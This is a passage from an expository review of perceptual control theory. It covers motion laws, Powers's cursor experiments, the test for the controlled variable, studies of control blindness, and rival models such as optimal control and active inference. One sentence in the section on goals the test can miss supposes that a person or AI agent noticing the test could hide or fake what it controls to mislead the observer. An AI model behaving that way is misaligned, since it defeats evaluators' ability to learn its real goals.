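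Marken and Shaffer also had a better argument, based on an experiment in which people used a mouse to move a cursor in an ellipse while a computer disturbed the cursor. In a typical 30-second trial, the cursor followed the law with an exponent of 0.3. The mouse movements had an exponent of 0.05, and curvature explained only about 1% of the variance in their speed. A control model reproduced the mouse movements with a correlation of 0.998. So the law described the movement the person wanted to see, much as the rhythm in Powers's Experiment 3 stayed on the screen when the hand movements became irregular.

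This result counts against attributing the law directly to the muscles, but it doesn't make the law an illusion in Powers's original sense. He derived the relation between a disturbance and an output, and the curvature of the cursor's path is neither. Marken, Kennaway and Gulrez (2022), in *Behavioral illusions*, use the term more broadly, for any regularity in behaviour that wrongly appears to reflect how the organism functions. If people slow the cursor in bends because they want it to move like that, the law is evidence about their references. Marken and Shaffer suggest this too, citing an experiment in which people adjusted a moving spot until its speed looked uniform, and chose an exponent close to a third. People may therefore be controlling D or something similar, which would keep D nearly constant.

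Some of the evidence for the law may be a more ordinary kind of artefact, produced by noise or data processing. Fraser, Di Luca and Cook (2025), in *Biological kinematics*, reviewed the usual calculations and found that several steps can produce the expected exponent even when the movement doesn't have it. For example, a common type of smoothing filter can make an ellipse drawn at constant speed, with a true exponent of zero, seem to obey the law. Maoz, Portugaly and colleagues had already shown, in *Noise and the two-thirds power law*, that random noise can do the same. Fraser and colleagues found no consensus on where the law comes from.

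### When the agent shows through

The derivation of the illusion assumes high gain, a steady reference and enough time for the agent to respond. When control is poor, the agent function becomes visible. With an ordinary stick, a person with a gain of 1 cancels half of any push on the cursor, and one with a gain of 2 cancels two thirds. An observer could easily tell these two people apart, but people with gains of 30 and 60 look almost the same.

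The power law provides two examples of this. Catavitello and colleagues asked ten people to draw ellipses on the inside of a tank, once when it was empty and once when it was full of water, in either order. Water resists the arm more strongly the faster it moves. If people had controlled the pen's movement perfectly, and wanted the same movement in both cases, they would have cancelled the extra resistance. But when they drew freely on the bottom of the tank, the average exponent was 0.32 in air and 0.27 in water. When they followed a template that fixed the shape, it was 0.34 and 0.29. The team used a smoothing filter of the type Fraser and colleagues warn about, but used it in both air and water, so it can't easily explain the difference.

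The second example is the robot arm in *Hierarchical Control of Visually-Guided Movements in a 3D-Printed Robot Arm*, whose reference was a point moving round an ellipse at constant speed. At low speeds, the arm's movement matched the reference. At the highest speed, about 40 centimetres a second, the arm drew a smaller ellipse, slowed down in the bends and followed the power law with an exponent of about a third. The law, which was not part of the reference, appeared because the arm could no longer follow the fastest parts of the movement.

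Sudden disturbances can reveal the agent function in the same way. Two controllers like Kennaway's, with gains of 10 and 100 per second, both cancel a disturbance almost completely if it builds up over a minute, and their outputs look identical. After a sudden push, the first takes about a tenth of a second to make most of its correction, and the second takes about a hundredth. Powers's quasi-static analysis leaves out such brief effects.

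Delays make some imperfection in control unavoidable. According to Kennaway, a controller like the one in the simulation is stable only if its gain is below about 1 divided by the delay. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the gain is limited to about 5 per second, so the controller will visibly lag behind anything that changes quickly.

However, simple correlations don't reveal the agent function even when disturbances are fast. Kennaway repeated the simulations with a disturbance that varied ten times as fast as the controller could settle. With a constant reference, the output still didn't correlate with the perception. With a varying reference, it didn't correlate with anything. To identify the agent function, an observer has to look at how the output develops after each change.

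### How engineers measure part of a loop

Engineers face the same problem when they want to measure one component of a running control system. They would often prefer to disconnect the component and test it alone, but they cannot safely do that with the pilot of an aircraft in flight. Records from normal operation can mislead them because each component's input depends on its own output.

The equations for the cursor show what to do about it:

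o = G(r − p)

p = ko + d

A plot of the cursor against the stick can describe either the environment or the agent, depending on where the changes start. If there is no disturbance and only the person's reference changes, then p = ko at every moment, so the plot shows k, the power of the stick, and contains no information about G. If the reference stays constant and only the disturbance changes, every change in the stick is −G times the change in the cursor, so the plot shows G, the person's sensitivity.

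If both are changing at once, the plot gives a mixture, as it did in the regression that turned a slope of −30 into +0.97. The remedy, as McRuer and Krendel proposed for pilots, is to compare the records with a test signal supplied from outside, which engineers call excitation. While a boiler's controller is running, an engineer can measure the boiler by varying the controller's pressure setting, or measure the controller by disturbing the steam pressure. A psychologist cannot set a living agent's reference directly and so has only the second option, but that is the one that measures the agent.

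The better the person controls the cursor, the harder it is to measure the gain. With a gain of 30 and an ordinary stick, a steady push of 10 millimetres moves the cursor by only about 0.3 millimetres, and the psychologist has to measure that movement accurately to find the gain. With a gain of 300, the cursor moves by 0.03 millimetres. Larger pushes, longer records and faster test signals all help, although a push that is too large or too fast may change how the person behaves. The psychologist also has to record the right perception. Someone studying the thermostat with the candle beside it could disturb the heating for weeks and still infer the wrong rule by measuring the temperature on the other side of the room.

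## How can an observer find out what an agent is controlling?

An observer has to know which variable an agent controls before they can measure how the agent controls it. Powers developed the test for the controlled variable to identify that variable. A control system cancels most of the effect of a disturbance on the variable it controls, so the observer guesses what the variable is, disturbs it and checks whether the agent cancels most of the effect.

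### The steps of the test

In *More Mind Readings*, Marken (2001) illustrates control with two rubber bands knotted together. An experimenter hooks a finger through one band and a volunteer hooks a finger through the other. The volunteer has agreed to keep the knot over a mark on the table. Suppose an observer who doesn't know this takes over the experimenter's end.

The observer starts by proposing a variable, such as the distance between the knot and the mark, then predicts what a disturbance would do to that distance if nobody opposed it. If the bands are equally stretchy, the knot sits halfway between the two fingers, so pulling one finger back by 10 centimetres should move the knot by 5. The observer pulls, and the knot moves by 2 millimetres. Several more pulls in different directions have just as little effect.

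Something is holding the knot in place, but it may not be the volunteer. The knot could have caught on a splinter. The observer must therefore check whether the volunteer's actions account for the missing movement. They do if the volunteer's finger has moved 9.6 centimetres in the opposite direction.

The prediction must also allow for passive forces. A marble in a bowl resists a sideways push, but it moves exactly as far as we would expect from its weight and the slope of the bowl, so its movement does not fall short of the prediction. Marken gives a similar example, a metal ball rolling down a slope. Someone who suspected that the ball was controlling its acceleration could make the slope steeper, and the acceleration would change just as Newton's laws predict.

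An agent can control only what it senses, so the observer should also hide the knot from the volunteer with a piece of card. If the pulls now move the knot, the proposal gains support. If the knot still doesn't move, the volunteer may be controlling something else, or judging the knot's position from the visible part of the band.

Even a proposal that passes all these checks may need refining. Marken points out that the volunteer could be treating the knot and the mark as parts of a pattern, such as a triangle. If there is a coin on the table, for example, the volunteer might be keeping the knot where it forms an equilateral triangle with the coin and the mark. As long as nobody touches the coin, the knot also stays at a constant distance from the mark. An observer can tell the two possibilities apart by sliding the coin, because only a volunteer who is controlling the triangle will move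 the knot to restore it.

If a disturbance has its full effect on the proposed variable, the observer rejects that variable and tries another. Marken describes how McBeath, Shaffer and Kaiser did this in 1995 with baseball outfielders. One theory was that fielders catch a fly ball by running so as to cancel its optical acceleration, the rate at which the ball's image speeds up or slows down in their view. The team put a video camera on the fielder's shoulder and found that optical acceleration varied greatly from one ball to another. But the image followed a straight line whatever path the ball took, so they concluded that fielders control the straightness of that line.

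This conclusion may also have been wrong, because a variable can stay steady when the agent is controlling a related one. In the same book, Marken reports that a simulated fielder behaved most like real fielders when it controlled the ball's optical velocity, rather than its optical acceleration or the straightness of its path.

### Estimating the reference

Once the observer knows which variable the agent is controlling, they still have to find the value the agent wants it to have. In his cursor experiments, Powers estimated this value by recording where the subject held the cursor before the disturbance began. This estimate is good only if the gain is high.

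A different method works even when the gain is low. In the equation o = G(r − p), the output is zero only when the perception equals the reference, so the observer can adjust the disturbance until the agent stops acting. If the computer pushes the cursor up by 10, a person who wants it at 10 can leave the stick in the middle, whatever their gain. Powers recommended the same method for animals that work for food. The experimenter adds free food until the animal stops pressing the lever, and the rate of free food at that point is an estimate of the animal's reference. An animal may also stop because it is tired, so it would be wise to remove the free food and check that the pressing resumes.

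An observer who assumes the wrong reference can mistake good control for bad, as with the subjects in Experiment 2 who chose their own cursor position. *Nature of Control* (Marken, 2014), an online tracking task, includes a measure that avoids this problem. The program measures how much the cursor's distance from the target varied and compares that with how much it would have varied if the player had done nothing. A player who steadily holds the cursor an inch to the right of the target still scores well.

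The observer can also estimate the reference by fitting a control model to a record of the behaviour. Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017), in *Control blindness*, did this with a film of the rubber-band demonstration. The two people worked on a whiteboard with pens instead of fingers, and the volunteer had to keep the knot over a dot. With the model's reference exactly at the dot, the model's pen movements differed from the volunteer's by about 7% of their range. With the reference 32 pixels to the left of the dot and 10 pixels from it vertically, the difference fell to 3%.

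The team realised that the volunteer was looking at the board from an angle, so the knot appeared to be over the dot when it was to one side. The volunteer was controlling the knot's apparent position, not its true position on the board. This plausibly explains an offset of about a fifth of the range of the volunteer's movements, but the team found the explanation only after seeing the data. They could have tested it by having the volunteer stand on the other side, which should have moved the offset to the other side too.

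### Four cursors and one handle

In Experiment 5, Powers showed each subject four cursors side by side, each moving up and down under its own random disturbance. A single handle affected all four equally, but it moved cursors 1 and 3 in one direction and cursors 2 and 4 in the other. Powers asked the subject to pick one cursor and hold it as steady as possible. The subject saw all four cursors and the handle moved all four, so an observer could not tell from either fact which one the subject had picked.

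To find it, Powers compared how much each cursor varied with how much it would have varied if the subject's hand had taken no account of it. When two influences are unrelated, their variances add, so the expected variance of a cursor is the variance due to the handle plus the variance due to that cursor's disturbance. If the hand is cancelling the disturbance, the observed variance will be much smaller. Powers expressed the comparison as a stability factor, S, and his reported values fit the formula

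S = 1 − √(expected variance / observed variance)

Suppose the disturbance has a variance of 100 and the handle contributes 96, so the cursor's expected variance is 196, but its observed variance is only 4. The ratio 196/4 is 49, its square root is 7, and S is 1 − 7 = −6. The cursor strays only a seventh as far as it would if the hand moved without regard to the cursor.

An S of zero means that the subject is not controlling the cursor, and a positive S means that the hand is making the cursor less steady. Powers usually found values between −4 and −9 for controlled cursors. For the other cursors, S varied around zero in short runs and was close to zero in ten-minute runs. The short runs varied more because the hand and a disturbance may happen to move together.

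These values don't measure loop gain. If a person with a gain of 30 followed the simple equations exactly, S would be about −42. Real subjects do worse, presumably because the disturbance keeps changing while they react to it and their hands are not perfectly steady.

Powers completed the test by covering cursors with a strip of cardboard. When he covered the cursor the subject was controlling, the subject could no longer control it. Covering any or all of the others made no difference.

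In Experiment 6, Powers kept the same display but asked subjects to hold some other aspect of it constant, without telling them what that might be. Most were baffled at first, and some needed broad hints, but most eventually saw that they could use the handle's opposite effects on odd and even cursors. For example, they could keep cursors 1 and 4 level with each other, or keep one a fixed distance above the other. They could also keep three cursors in a straight line or at a constant angle. Powers counted 16 quantities that a subject could hold steady in this display, apparently including the positions of the four single cursors. Using the handle, a subject could control only one of them at a time.

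If a subject keeps cursors 1 and 4 level, the two still wander up and down together. An observer who considers only single cursors will miss this, but can get a clue from the stability factor. If the handle's effect is o and the disturbances are d₁ and d₄, each with a variance of 1, then cursor 1 is at o + d₁ and cursor 4 is at −o + d₄. To keep them level, the subject must make o equal to (d₄ − d₁)/2, which puts both cursors at (d₁ + d₄)/2, halfway between the two disturbances.

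The observed variance of cursor 1 is then 0.5. The expected variance is 1.5, with 0.5 from the handle and 1 from the disturbance, so S is about −0.7. Cursor 4 gives the same result, while cursors 2 and 3 have an S of zero. When the observer tests the difference between cursors 1 and 4, the expected variance is 4 and the observed variance is almost zero, so S is strongly negative. A mildly negative S can therefore mean that the observer has found part of what the agent is controlling, although it can also arise by chance in a short run.

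### When the agent changes its mind

An agent may change its goal during the test. In an experiment first published in 1983, Marken showed participants a small square above a small diamond. A joystick moved both symbols sideways, and a separate, slowly changing disturbance also acted on each one. Participants had to move one symbol back and forth in any way they liked, and switch to the other whenever they heard a tone. An observer could not tell from the symbols' paths which one a participant meant to move.

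A computer continually tested whether the participant was controlling the square. Marken used the plain ratio of expected to observed variance, where 1 meant no control and higher values meant better control. On this scale, the cursor with an S of −6 would score 49. The computer recorded the ratio at the end of seven successive periods. For one participant, the values rose and fell as the participant switched between symbols: 1.86, 1.14, 2.01, 0.96, 1.96, 0.73 and 1.62. The other participant's results had the same pattern but smaller differences, with high values between 1.20 and 1.43. When someone moved the joystick without looking at the screen, the regular alternation disappeared, although one of the seven values reached 1.26.

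These ratios are low because the participants kept moving the square on purpose. Suppose a person controls the square perfectly, with variance R in the intended movement and V in the disturbance. The square's observed variance is R. The hand must produce the intended movement minus the disturbance, so its variance is R + V. Adding the disturbance's variance gives an expected variance of R + 2V, so the ratio of expected to observed variance is 1 + 2V/R. If R is ten times V, the ratio is only 1.2, which is hard to distinguish from chance even though control is perfect.

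In a later paper in the same book, Marken recommends checking whether the disturbance has any systematic effect on the candidate variable. In the example with a ratio of 1.2, the controlled square's position is uncorrelated with its disturbance. The diamond's position has a correlation of about 0.29 with its disturbance, because nothing is cancelling that disturbance. The observer needs a fairly long record to tell 0.29 from zero, but the agent is more likely to switch goals during a longer record.

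*The Test for the Controlled Variable*, an online demonstration, presents the experiment as a game. The player uses one of three on-screen characters to eat or dodge doughnuts, and the computer tries to identify which one the player is moving on purpose. When it succeeds, that character changes into someone else, and the player can switch to another.

### Comparing simulations

Sometimes the observer cannot disturb one candidate variable without disturbing the others, or the agent cannot oppose the disturbance. The observer can then build several control models that differ only in which variable they control, run each under the conditions the agent faced, and see which behaves most like the agent.

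Marken reports that in 1971 Powers compared two models of rats that pressed a lever to avoid electric shocks. The first model controlled the average rate of shocks, and the second controlled the probability of a shock within a fixed period. Both came within one press a minute of the rats' behaviour, but the second fitted significantly better.

Marken later applied the method to a task in which the goal seems obvious. A target moves up and down a screen, and a person uses a mouse to keep a cursor level with it. The cursor is some way to one side of the target. The person could be controlling the vertical distance between the two or the slope of an imaginary line joining them. Both are zero when the cursor and target are level.

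Marken distinguished between the two possibilities by changing the horizontal gap. If the cursor is 1 centimetre too low, the line slopes by about 11 degrees when the gap is 5 centimetres, but by only about 3 degrees when the gap is 20. Someone who controls the slope should therefore react less strongly to the same vertical distance when the gap is wide. People could not change the gap with the mouse, so they could not cancel the disturbance, and the evidence had to come from how well they tracked the target.

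Two people each completed ten one-minute runs with gaps of up to 20 centimetres, and both tracked less accurately as the gap widened. A model that controlled the slope accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy between gaps, and a model that controlled the distance accounted for 51%. Marken then added to the distance model the assumption that people don't notice small distances, and that the smallest distance they notice grows with the gap. The distance model then matched their accuracy, but Marken had to estimate four additional quantities. The slope model matched the same results with only random noise added, equally strong at every gap. It was also closer to both people's moment-to-moment movements.

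This is good evidence against the distance models that Marken tried, but comparing models can only identify the best of those included. For example, Marken could have added noise instead of a threshold, on the assumption that people judge distance less consistently across a wide gap. That model might have fitted the movements better.

### What people see when they only watch

When we wonder what someone is doing, we usually watch and guess. Willett and colleagues studied how well this works by showing people a 32-second film of the rubber-band demonstration and asking them what instruction the person on the left was following.

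| Viewers | Number | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors to university open days | About 100 | 0 |
| Online viewers new to the demonstration | 203 | 26 |
| Open-day visitors told to watch the knot | 40 | 5 |
| Open-day visitors told to watch the pen | 39 | 4 |

In a film that Willett and colleagues showed to viewers, the person on the left was keeping a knot over a dot. Viewers thought the person was drawing two boxing kangaroos, a horse or a map of Crete, copying the other person, or letting the rubber band guide the pen. When the researchers told viewers in the first two groups the correct answer and showed them the film again, most found the answer believable. The researchers called the failure to notice what someone is controlling "control blindness".

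Willett and colleagues concluded that the problem was probably not a lack of attention, because telling people to watch the knot hardly helped. But on a scale from 0 (none of the time) to 10 (all of it), the people given that instruction rated their time looking at the knot at only 4.8 on average, and their time looking at the pen at 4.3. The instruction had some effect, since those told to watch the pen rated their time on the knot at 1.0, but it did not keep people's eyes on the knot.

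Another common wrong answer, that the person on the left was doing the opposite of the person on the right, was also reasonable. With equally stretchy bands, mirroring the other person produces the same marks as keeping the knot still, so viewers couldn't tell from the film which one the person intended. We know only because the experimenters set the goal. The team's control model doesn't settle the question either. Its pen movements had a correlation of 0.98 with the real ones, but a model that simply mirrored the other pen would have done about as well.

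A thicker, stiffer band on the volunteer's side would have shown whether the volunteer was trying to keep the knot over the dot or mirror the other person's movements. As Marken explains, a volunteer who is keeping the knot still then needs to move much less for each pull. A volunteer who is mirroring the other person would move as far as before, and the knot would no longer stay over the dot.

In *Observers fail to detect that behavior is the control of perception*, Mansell, Curtis and Zink (2019) tested 164 participants in pairs, with one member of each pair watching the other in the same room rather than on film. The person being watched used a mouse to keep a dot in the centre of a circle while a computer disturbed the dot with an inverted pattern of the handwritten word "hello". To cancel the disturbance, they had to trace the word with the mouse, and the screen showed the trace. Most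 observers inferred that the instruction was to write "hello". The mouse users described their task as keeping the dot in the circle and didn't realise that their movements had spelled out a word.

Observers seem to be better at identifying what an agent is controlling if they can interfere. In an earlier experiment, Jordon (1988) had 160 people watch an operator use a mouse to control the position of an x on a screen against disturbances the viewers could not see. An o on the same screen showed the movements of the mouse. After three minutes, Jordon asked which letter better represented the operator's behaviour. Of those who saw the operator work without a break, 87.5% chose the o, compared with 80% of those who saw the operator let go of the mouse during the second minute.

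In a second experiment, 80 people could push either letter with a joystick. The figures fell to 70% without a break and 52.5% with one. Pushing the x and seeing the operator bring it back is a crude version of the test for the controlled variable. However, Jordon's question was ambiguous. In ordinary English, the mouse movements were the operator's behaviour, so some people may have chosen the o while understanding that the operator was trying to control the x. Willett and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by asking about the instruction.

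### Goals the test can miss

The test can't find a goal that nothing disturbs. A thermostat set to 20 degrees leaves the heating off all summer, so an observer who visits only in July will see no sign that it controls anything. A disturbance may also be too small. Pilots who ignore minor deviations, for example, would seem not to care about the aircraft's height until a push took it outside the range they tolerated. Too large a disturbance can also mislead. The car on the 7-degree hill slows down even though its cruise control has opened the throttle fully, so an observer who looked at the speed but not the throttle would wrongly conclude that nothing was controlling the speed.

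The test also depends on the observer thinking of the right candidate. Changing the pulls on the rubber band would soon show that the volunteer was not trying to draw a kangaroo, since the kangaroo would disappear, but it would not suggest the knot. Marken describes the task as finding which of the observer's own perceptions corresponds to the one the agent controls. This is harder when the agent's senses are very different from the observer's. Someone studying a dog on a scent trail could test one visible feature of the path after another and never consider the smell.

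An agent may have several goals at once. Willett and colleagues note that the volunteer kept the knot over the dot as a way of following instructions. Disturbing the knot reveals the lower goal of keeping it over the dot, but not the higher goal of following instructions. The experimenter could test the higher goal by asking the volunteer to stop. A volunteer who was only following instructions would stop, but one who had begun to enjoy the game might continue.

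If two goals conflict, the test can identify a reference that the agent doesn't have. Suppose one control system inside a person tries to keep the cursor at 0 while another tries to keep it at 10, and each has a gain of 15. Their combined output is

o = 15(0 − p) + 15(10 − p) = 30(5 − p)

This is exactly the rule of a single system with a gain of 30 and a reference of 5. The person will hold the cursor at about 5 against every push, and an observer who records only the stick and cursor cannot tell that neither system has a reference of 5.

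A person or AI agent that notices the test may behave differently because of it. A volunteer who wanted to hide an interest in the knot could let the observer pull it away, but the knot would then be in the wrong place for as long as the volunteer pretended, so a long disturbance is harder to tolerate than a short one. A volunteer could also defend the knot only to mislead the observer. The observer would then be right to conclude that the volunteer was controlling the knot, but wrong to expect this to continue after the test.

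## How well do control models predict behaviour compared with their rivals?

Once we have estimated an agent's reference and gain under one set of conditions, a control model should predict what the agent will do under others. We can test this by giving a person and several kinds of model the same task, then changing the task without changing the models.

### One tracking task, three models

In *Models and their worlds*, Bourbon and Powers (1993) studied a single participant, who moved a handle to keep a cursor between two target marks on a screen. In the first phase, the marks moved up and down at a constant speed, taking 2.8 seconds each way. Once the participant had practised enough, Bourbon and Powers fitted three models to a minute of tracking. Below, h is the handle's position and t is the target's position.

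The stimulus-response model was a regression line, h = 0.89t − 0.8, in which the target's position alone determined the handle's. The second model stood for cognitive theories in which the brain plans a movement and sends commands to the muscles. It assumed that the participant had learned the target's regular motion perfectly, and it went on producing that motion whatever happened later. The third was a control model:

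rate of change of h = 8.64(r − p)

Here p is the height of the cursor above the target and r is the height the participant seemed to want, which was about −1 on a screen 200 units high. Bourbon and Powers used the data to estimate two quantities for the stimulus-response model, two for the control model and none for the plan.

In the second phase, the target's speed varied at random from one sweep to the next. In the third, a slowly changing random disturbance also pushed the cursor. Each model's predictions were made before the participant did a single run without practice. The table gives the correlation between the handle movements each model predicted and the participant's.

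| Model | Regular target | Irregular target | Irregular target and disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus-response | 0.977 | 0.989 | 0.296 |
| Plan | 0.977 | 0.230 | 0.119 |
| Control | 0.989 | 0.981 | 0.996 |

Only the control model still worked after the disturbance began. The plan had already failed, as soon as the target became irregular, and the stimulus-response model failed because it kept moving the handle with the target without correcting the cursor's position.

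The table's second-phase figure for the stimulus-response model, 0.989, looks wrong. The model's handle position is a straight-line function of the target's position, so it must correlate with the participant's handle exactly as strongly as the target does. Bourbon and Powers give the target's correlation as 0.966. If 0.966 is right, the control model did best in all three phases.

High correlations are also easier to get than they look, because a model and a person who both track the target well will move their cursors in similar ways. In the third phase, the participant's cursor had a correlation of 0.940 with the target, so a model that kept its cursor exactly on the target would have had the same correlation with the participant's cursor. The control model's correlation was 0.969. This reduces the unexplained variance from about 12% to 6%, so the model reproduced some of the participant's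 mistakes.

Neither of the losing models could respond to the cursor. Bourbon and Powers replied that a planner that kept revising its plan in response to the cursor would be a control system. The experiment shows that people need feedback to do this task, but it doesn't distinguish perceptual control theory from its main current rivals, which also include feedback.

### Thirteen studies, 53 people

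In his doctoral thesis, *An investigation of the proof-of-concept for a perceptual control approach* (2018), Parker reviewed every study he could find that had simulated people's manual tracking with a perceptual control model. A later version appeared in a journal as *A systematic evaluation of the evidence for perceptual control theory* (2020). The 13 studies had 53 participants in total, and the largest had 20. By Parker's count, five studies, including "Models and their worlds", had one of their own authors as the only participant.

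Most of the models had only two or three adjustable parameters, so they were unlikely to fit noise in the data. Six studies reported correlations between the model's cursor and the person's, ranging from 0.961 to 0.999. But only three studies compared a control model with one that had no feedback, and Parker thought that two of these, including Bourbon and Powers's, had not specified the rival model well enough. He also counted only four studies that tested a model on runs not used to fit it, although Bourbon and Powers's second and third phases seem to make theirs a fifth.

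The best evidence in the review concerns differences between individuals. In the 2017 study of 20 participants by Parker and others, a model fitted to one person's tracking predicted that person's later runs, up to a week afterwards, better than a model based on everyone else. Including each person's own reference made the predictions more accurate, even though everyone was told to keep the cursor on the target. A small, stable offset could also come from misjudging position, as it did for the volunteer who saw the whiteboard from an angle.

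### Chicks that chased their food away

If the environment reverses the effect of an agent's actions, negative feedback becomes positive, and a control loop that keeps responding to errors in the same way should push the controlled variable further and further from its reference.

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, tested this with 40 hungry chicks in a straight alley containing a food cup. Whenever a chick moved, a motor moved the cup in the same direction, half as far for 20 of the chicks and twice as far for the other 20. Suppose the cup is 8 centimetres ahead and the chick walks 4 centimetres towards it. If the cup moves half as far, the gap shrinks to 6 centimetres, but if it moves twice as far, the gap grows to 12. In the second case, the chick can reach the cup only by walking 8 centimetres away from it, while the cup moves 16 and catches up.

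For half the chicks in each group, only the cup moved. For the others, all their visible surroundings moved with it. Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the cup each time.

| What moved | Cup moved half as far | Cup moved twice as far |
|---|---|---|
| Cup only | 99% of trials successful | 35% |
| Cup and surroundings | 94% | 22% |

When Hershberger switched the motor off, all four groups succeeded in at least 96% of trials. The chicks therefore had no trouble walking to food, and a moving cup alone did not confuse them. Chicks in the reversed condition kept chasing the cup away, some so fast that they slipped and fell.

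Chick No. 3, in the hardest condition, succeeded in 54 of its last 60 trials. It walked sideways with its head up, looking at the wall above the cup, until the glitter tape marking the cup's position was directly in front of it. Then it lowered its head and ate. If it lowered its head too soon or too late, it chased the cup away like the other chicks. Hershberger concluded that No. 3 had found a different way to do the task and had not reversed how it approached food.

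The experiment counts against any theory in which a chick quickly learns how its movements affect the cup and chooses the ones that work. It is weaker evidence for an internal reference, because a simple reflex of walking towards visible food would also make a chick follow the cup. Hershberger thought the result confirmed Powers's theory, but acknowledged that the theory also allows for reorganisation, which might eventually have reversed the chicks' corrections. Unless the theory specifies how long reorganisation should take, it could fit the chicks' success as well as their failure.

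In a 1995 message reprinted with Bourbon and Powers's paper, Powers described an experiment in which he and Marken reversed the effect of the handle without warning while someone was tracking a target. For about 0.4 seconds, the person and the control model both moved away from the target in much the same way. Then the person regained control, but the model didn't. Powers and Marken added a second level that reversed the direction of correction when it detected a runaway, and the model worked again. Powers valued the failure because it showed them how to improve the model. But if control theorists can repair their model this way, they can hardly object when a cognitive theorist repairs a plan by adding feedback.

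### Costs instead of references

One rival is optimal feedback control. The modeller assigns penalties to outcomes and actions, then calculates which rule for turning what the agent senses into movement gives the lowest expected total penalty. *Thermodynamic Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) includes a common version in a short survey of models of computer users. In this version, the body and the device form a single system and the penalties are quadratic, meaning they depend on the squares of quantities such as error and effort.

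Optimal control models predict that people will correct only the deviations that matter to the task. Suppose someone adjusts the length of one bar with each hand, and the two lengths must add up to 10 centimetres. Both bars are 5 centimetres long when a disturbance lengthens the left one by 2. A person with a reference of 5 for each bar would shorten the left one by nearly 2. An optimal controller that minimises the sum of squared efforts would shorten both by about 1, because that sum is 2 for two efforts of 1 but 4 for a single effort of 2. It would leave the bars at about 6 and 4 centimetres and would not make them equal again.

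This experiment could distinguish those two models, but a person with a single reference of 10 for the total length would also end up with 6 and 4 if the error drove both hands equally. Similarly, Powers's subjects who kept two cursors level let both wander up and down together. The result would therefore show which variable the person was controlling, but not whether costs or references described the behaviour better.

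In the simplest case, the two descriptions give the same equation. Suppose a person with a cursor and a stick chooses the stick position, o, that minimises

(r − p)² + w·o²

where p = o + d as before, and w is the importance of effort compared with error. Setting the derivative with respect to o to zero gives

o = (r − d)/(1 + w)

The control model's solution is o = G(r − d)/(1 + G), which is identical if w = 1/G. Someone with a gain of 30 therefore behaves exactly like someone who gives error 30 times as much weight as effort.

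The predictions differ if the stick becomes ten times weaker. A person whose gain is still 30 will cancel 75% of any push on the cursor. A person who still minimises the same cost will cancel only 23%, because correcting the push now takes too much effort. Real people might do neither. *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction* (2024) cites work by McRuer and Jex in which pilots changed how they controlled an aircraft when its properties changed, and so shaped the properties of the whole loop. To keep the loop gain at 30 with the weaker stick, a person would have to become ten times as sensitive, and would still cancel 97% of the push.

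### Can feedback keep up?

A simple control loop has a delay, so it should lag behind any moving target. According to Parker, people lag roughly 180 to 450 milliseconds behind unpredictable targets, but they can follow a regular to-and-fro movement with no lag.

Bourbon and Powers's control model had no delay, but the 2017 study of 20 people estimated a delay of about 0.18 seconds. With that delay, a controller of this type swings back and forth ever more widely if its gain exceeds 8.7 per second (π/2 divided by the delay). Bourbon and Powers had fitted a gain of 8.64, so their model would have been barely stable. Its close fit therefore doesn't show that a simple loop can work despite the delays in a human arm.

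Feedforward models avoid the problem by sending a command based on the target, without waiting for an error to develop. Most also use feedback to correct errors in the command. In model predictive control, for example, the system plans only a short way ahead and makes a new plan at every step. Bourbon and Powers said that this kind of planner would really be a control system.

In *Feedback and feedforward control are differentially delayed in cerebellar ataxia* (2025), Cao, Wilkinson and colleagues looked for a separate feedforward path. They tested 17 people with ataxia, a loss of coordination caused here by damage to the cerebellum, and 18 people of similar age without it. In virtual reality, each person moved a hand to keep a cursor on an unpredictably moving target while an unrelated disturbance also moved the cursor.

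If a single loop responds only to the distance between cursor and target, raising the target by a centimetre has the same effect as lowering the cursor by a centimetre, so the hand must respond identically to both. A separate path from the target to the hand would make the responses differ. Cao and colleagues described their results using a feedforward path with two adjustable quantities (a gain and a delay) and a feedback path with three (a gain, a delay and the rate at which past errors fade).

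| | People without ataxia | People with ataxia |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward delay | 185 milliseconds | 245 milliseconds |
| Feedback delay | 123 milliseconds | 144 milliseconds |
| Feedback gain | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Both groups also tracked better when they could see the next half-second of the target's path, and the people without ataxia improved more.

These results count against the simplest control model, but a hierarchy of control systems might explain them. The disturbance moved the cursor people saw but not the hand they felt. Someone who also controlled the felt position of the hand, with a reference that followed the target, would respond differently to the target and to the disturbance.

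Parker, Weightman and colleagues (2020), in *Sensorimotor delays in tracking may be compensated by negative feedback control*, offer another explanation that keeps the feedback loop. They suggest that a target's speed biases where people see it. Suppose someone's visual system registers where a target was 200 milliseconds ago, then adds the distance the target would have covered since then if its speed hadn't changed. If the target moves smoothly up and down once every four seconds, this reduces the lag in its perceived position from 200 milliseconds to about 6. If it moves up and down once a second, the lag is still 57 milliseconds, and the movement looks 60% larger than it is.

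This needs no model of the world beyond a sense of speed. But unpredictable targets also have a visible speed, so the suggestion doesn't by itself explain why people lag further behind them. It also doesn't explain how people can keep following a regular target, though less accurately, after it disappears from view. Powers's theory has an "imagination mode" in which a remembered signal replaces a perception, but at the time of Parker's thesis nobody had tested this mode in a model of tracking.

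### An expectation that works like a reference

In active inference, the brain acts to make its predictions come true. In *Priors and proprioceptive predictions*, Parr, Ramstead and Friston describe a motor command as a prediction of sensation from the muscles, which can be about the present as well as the future. Reflexes in the spinal cord and brainstem then contract the muscles until the sensation matches the prediction.

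Here a prior expectation serves as the reference, and the brain's confidence in the prediction, which Parr and colleagues call precision, serves as the gain. The difference between prediction and sensation, multiplied by the precision, drives the movement, just as G(r − p) does in a control model. Parr and colleagues derive the basic loop of perceptual control theory from their own equations by assuming that the body settles very quickly into the state that the action specifies. They consider the two theories largely compatible, but mention a 2025 paper in which Mansell, Gulrez and Landman argue otherwise.

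*Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction* quotes the proposal that only active inference has "anticipatory or feedforward aspects". In Parr and colleagues' version, the nervous system represents speeds and accelerations and uses them to project a short way into the future. Parker and colleagues' feedback model does something very similar with speed alone, so the difference may be more between particular models than between the theories.

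The theories also disagree about what a perception is. In Powers's theory, it is a signal from the senses, and the reference doesn't alter it. In active inference, it is a belief that combines the evidence of the senses with the prior expectation. If the cursor is at 14 and a person expects it at 10, someone equally confident in their senses and their expectation would believe it was at 12. An experimenter could ask people to judge the cursor's height while trying to hold it at different places, and see whether their goals biased their judgements. If there were no bias, a defender of active inference could still say that people trusted their eyes much more than their expectation.

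### High jumpers and rockets

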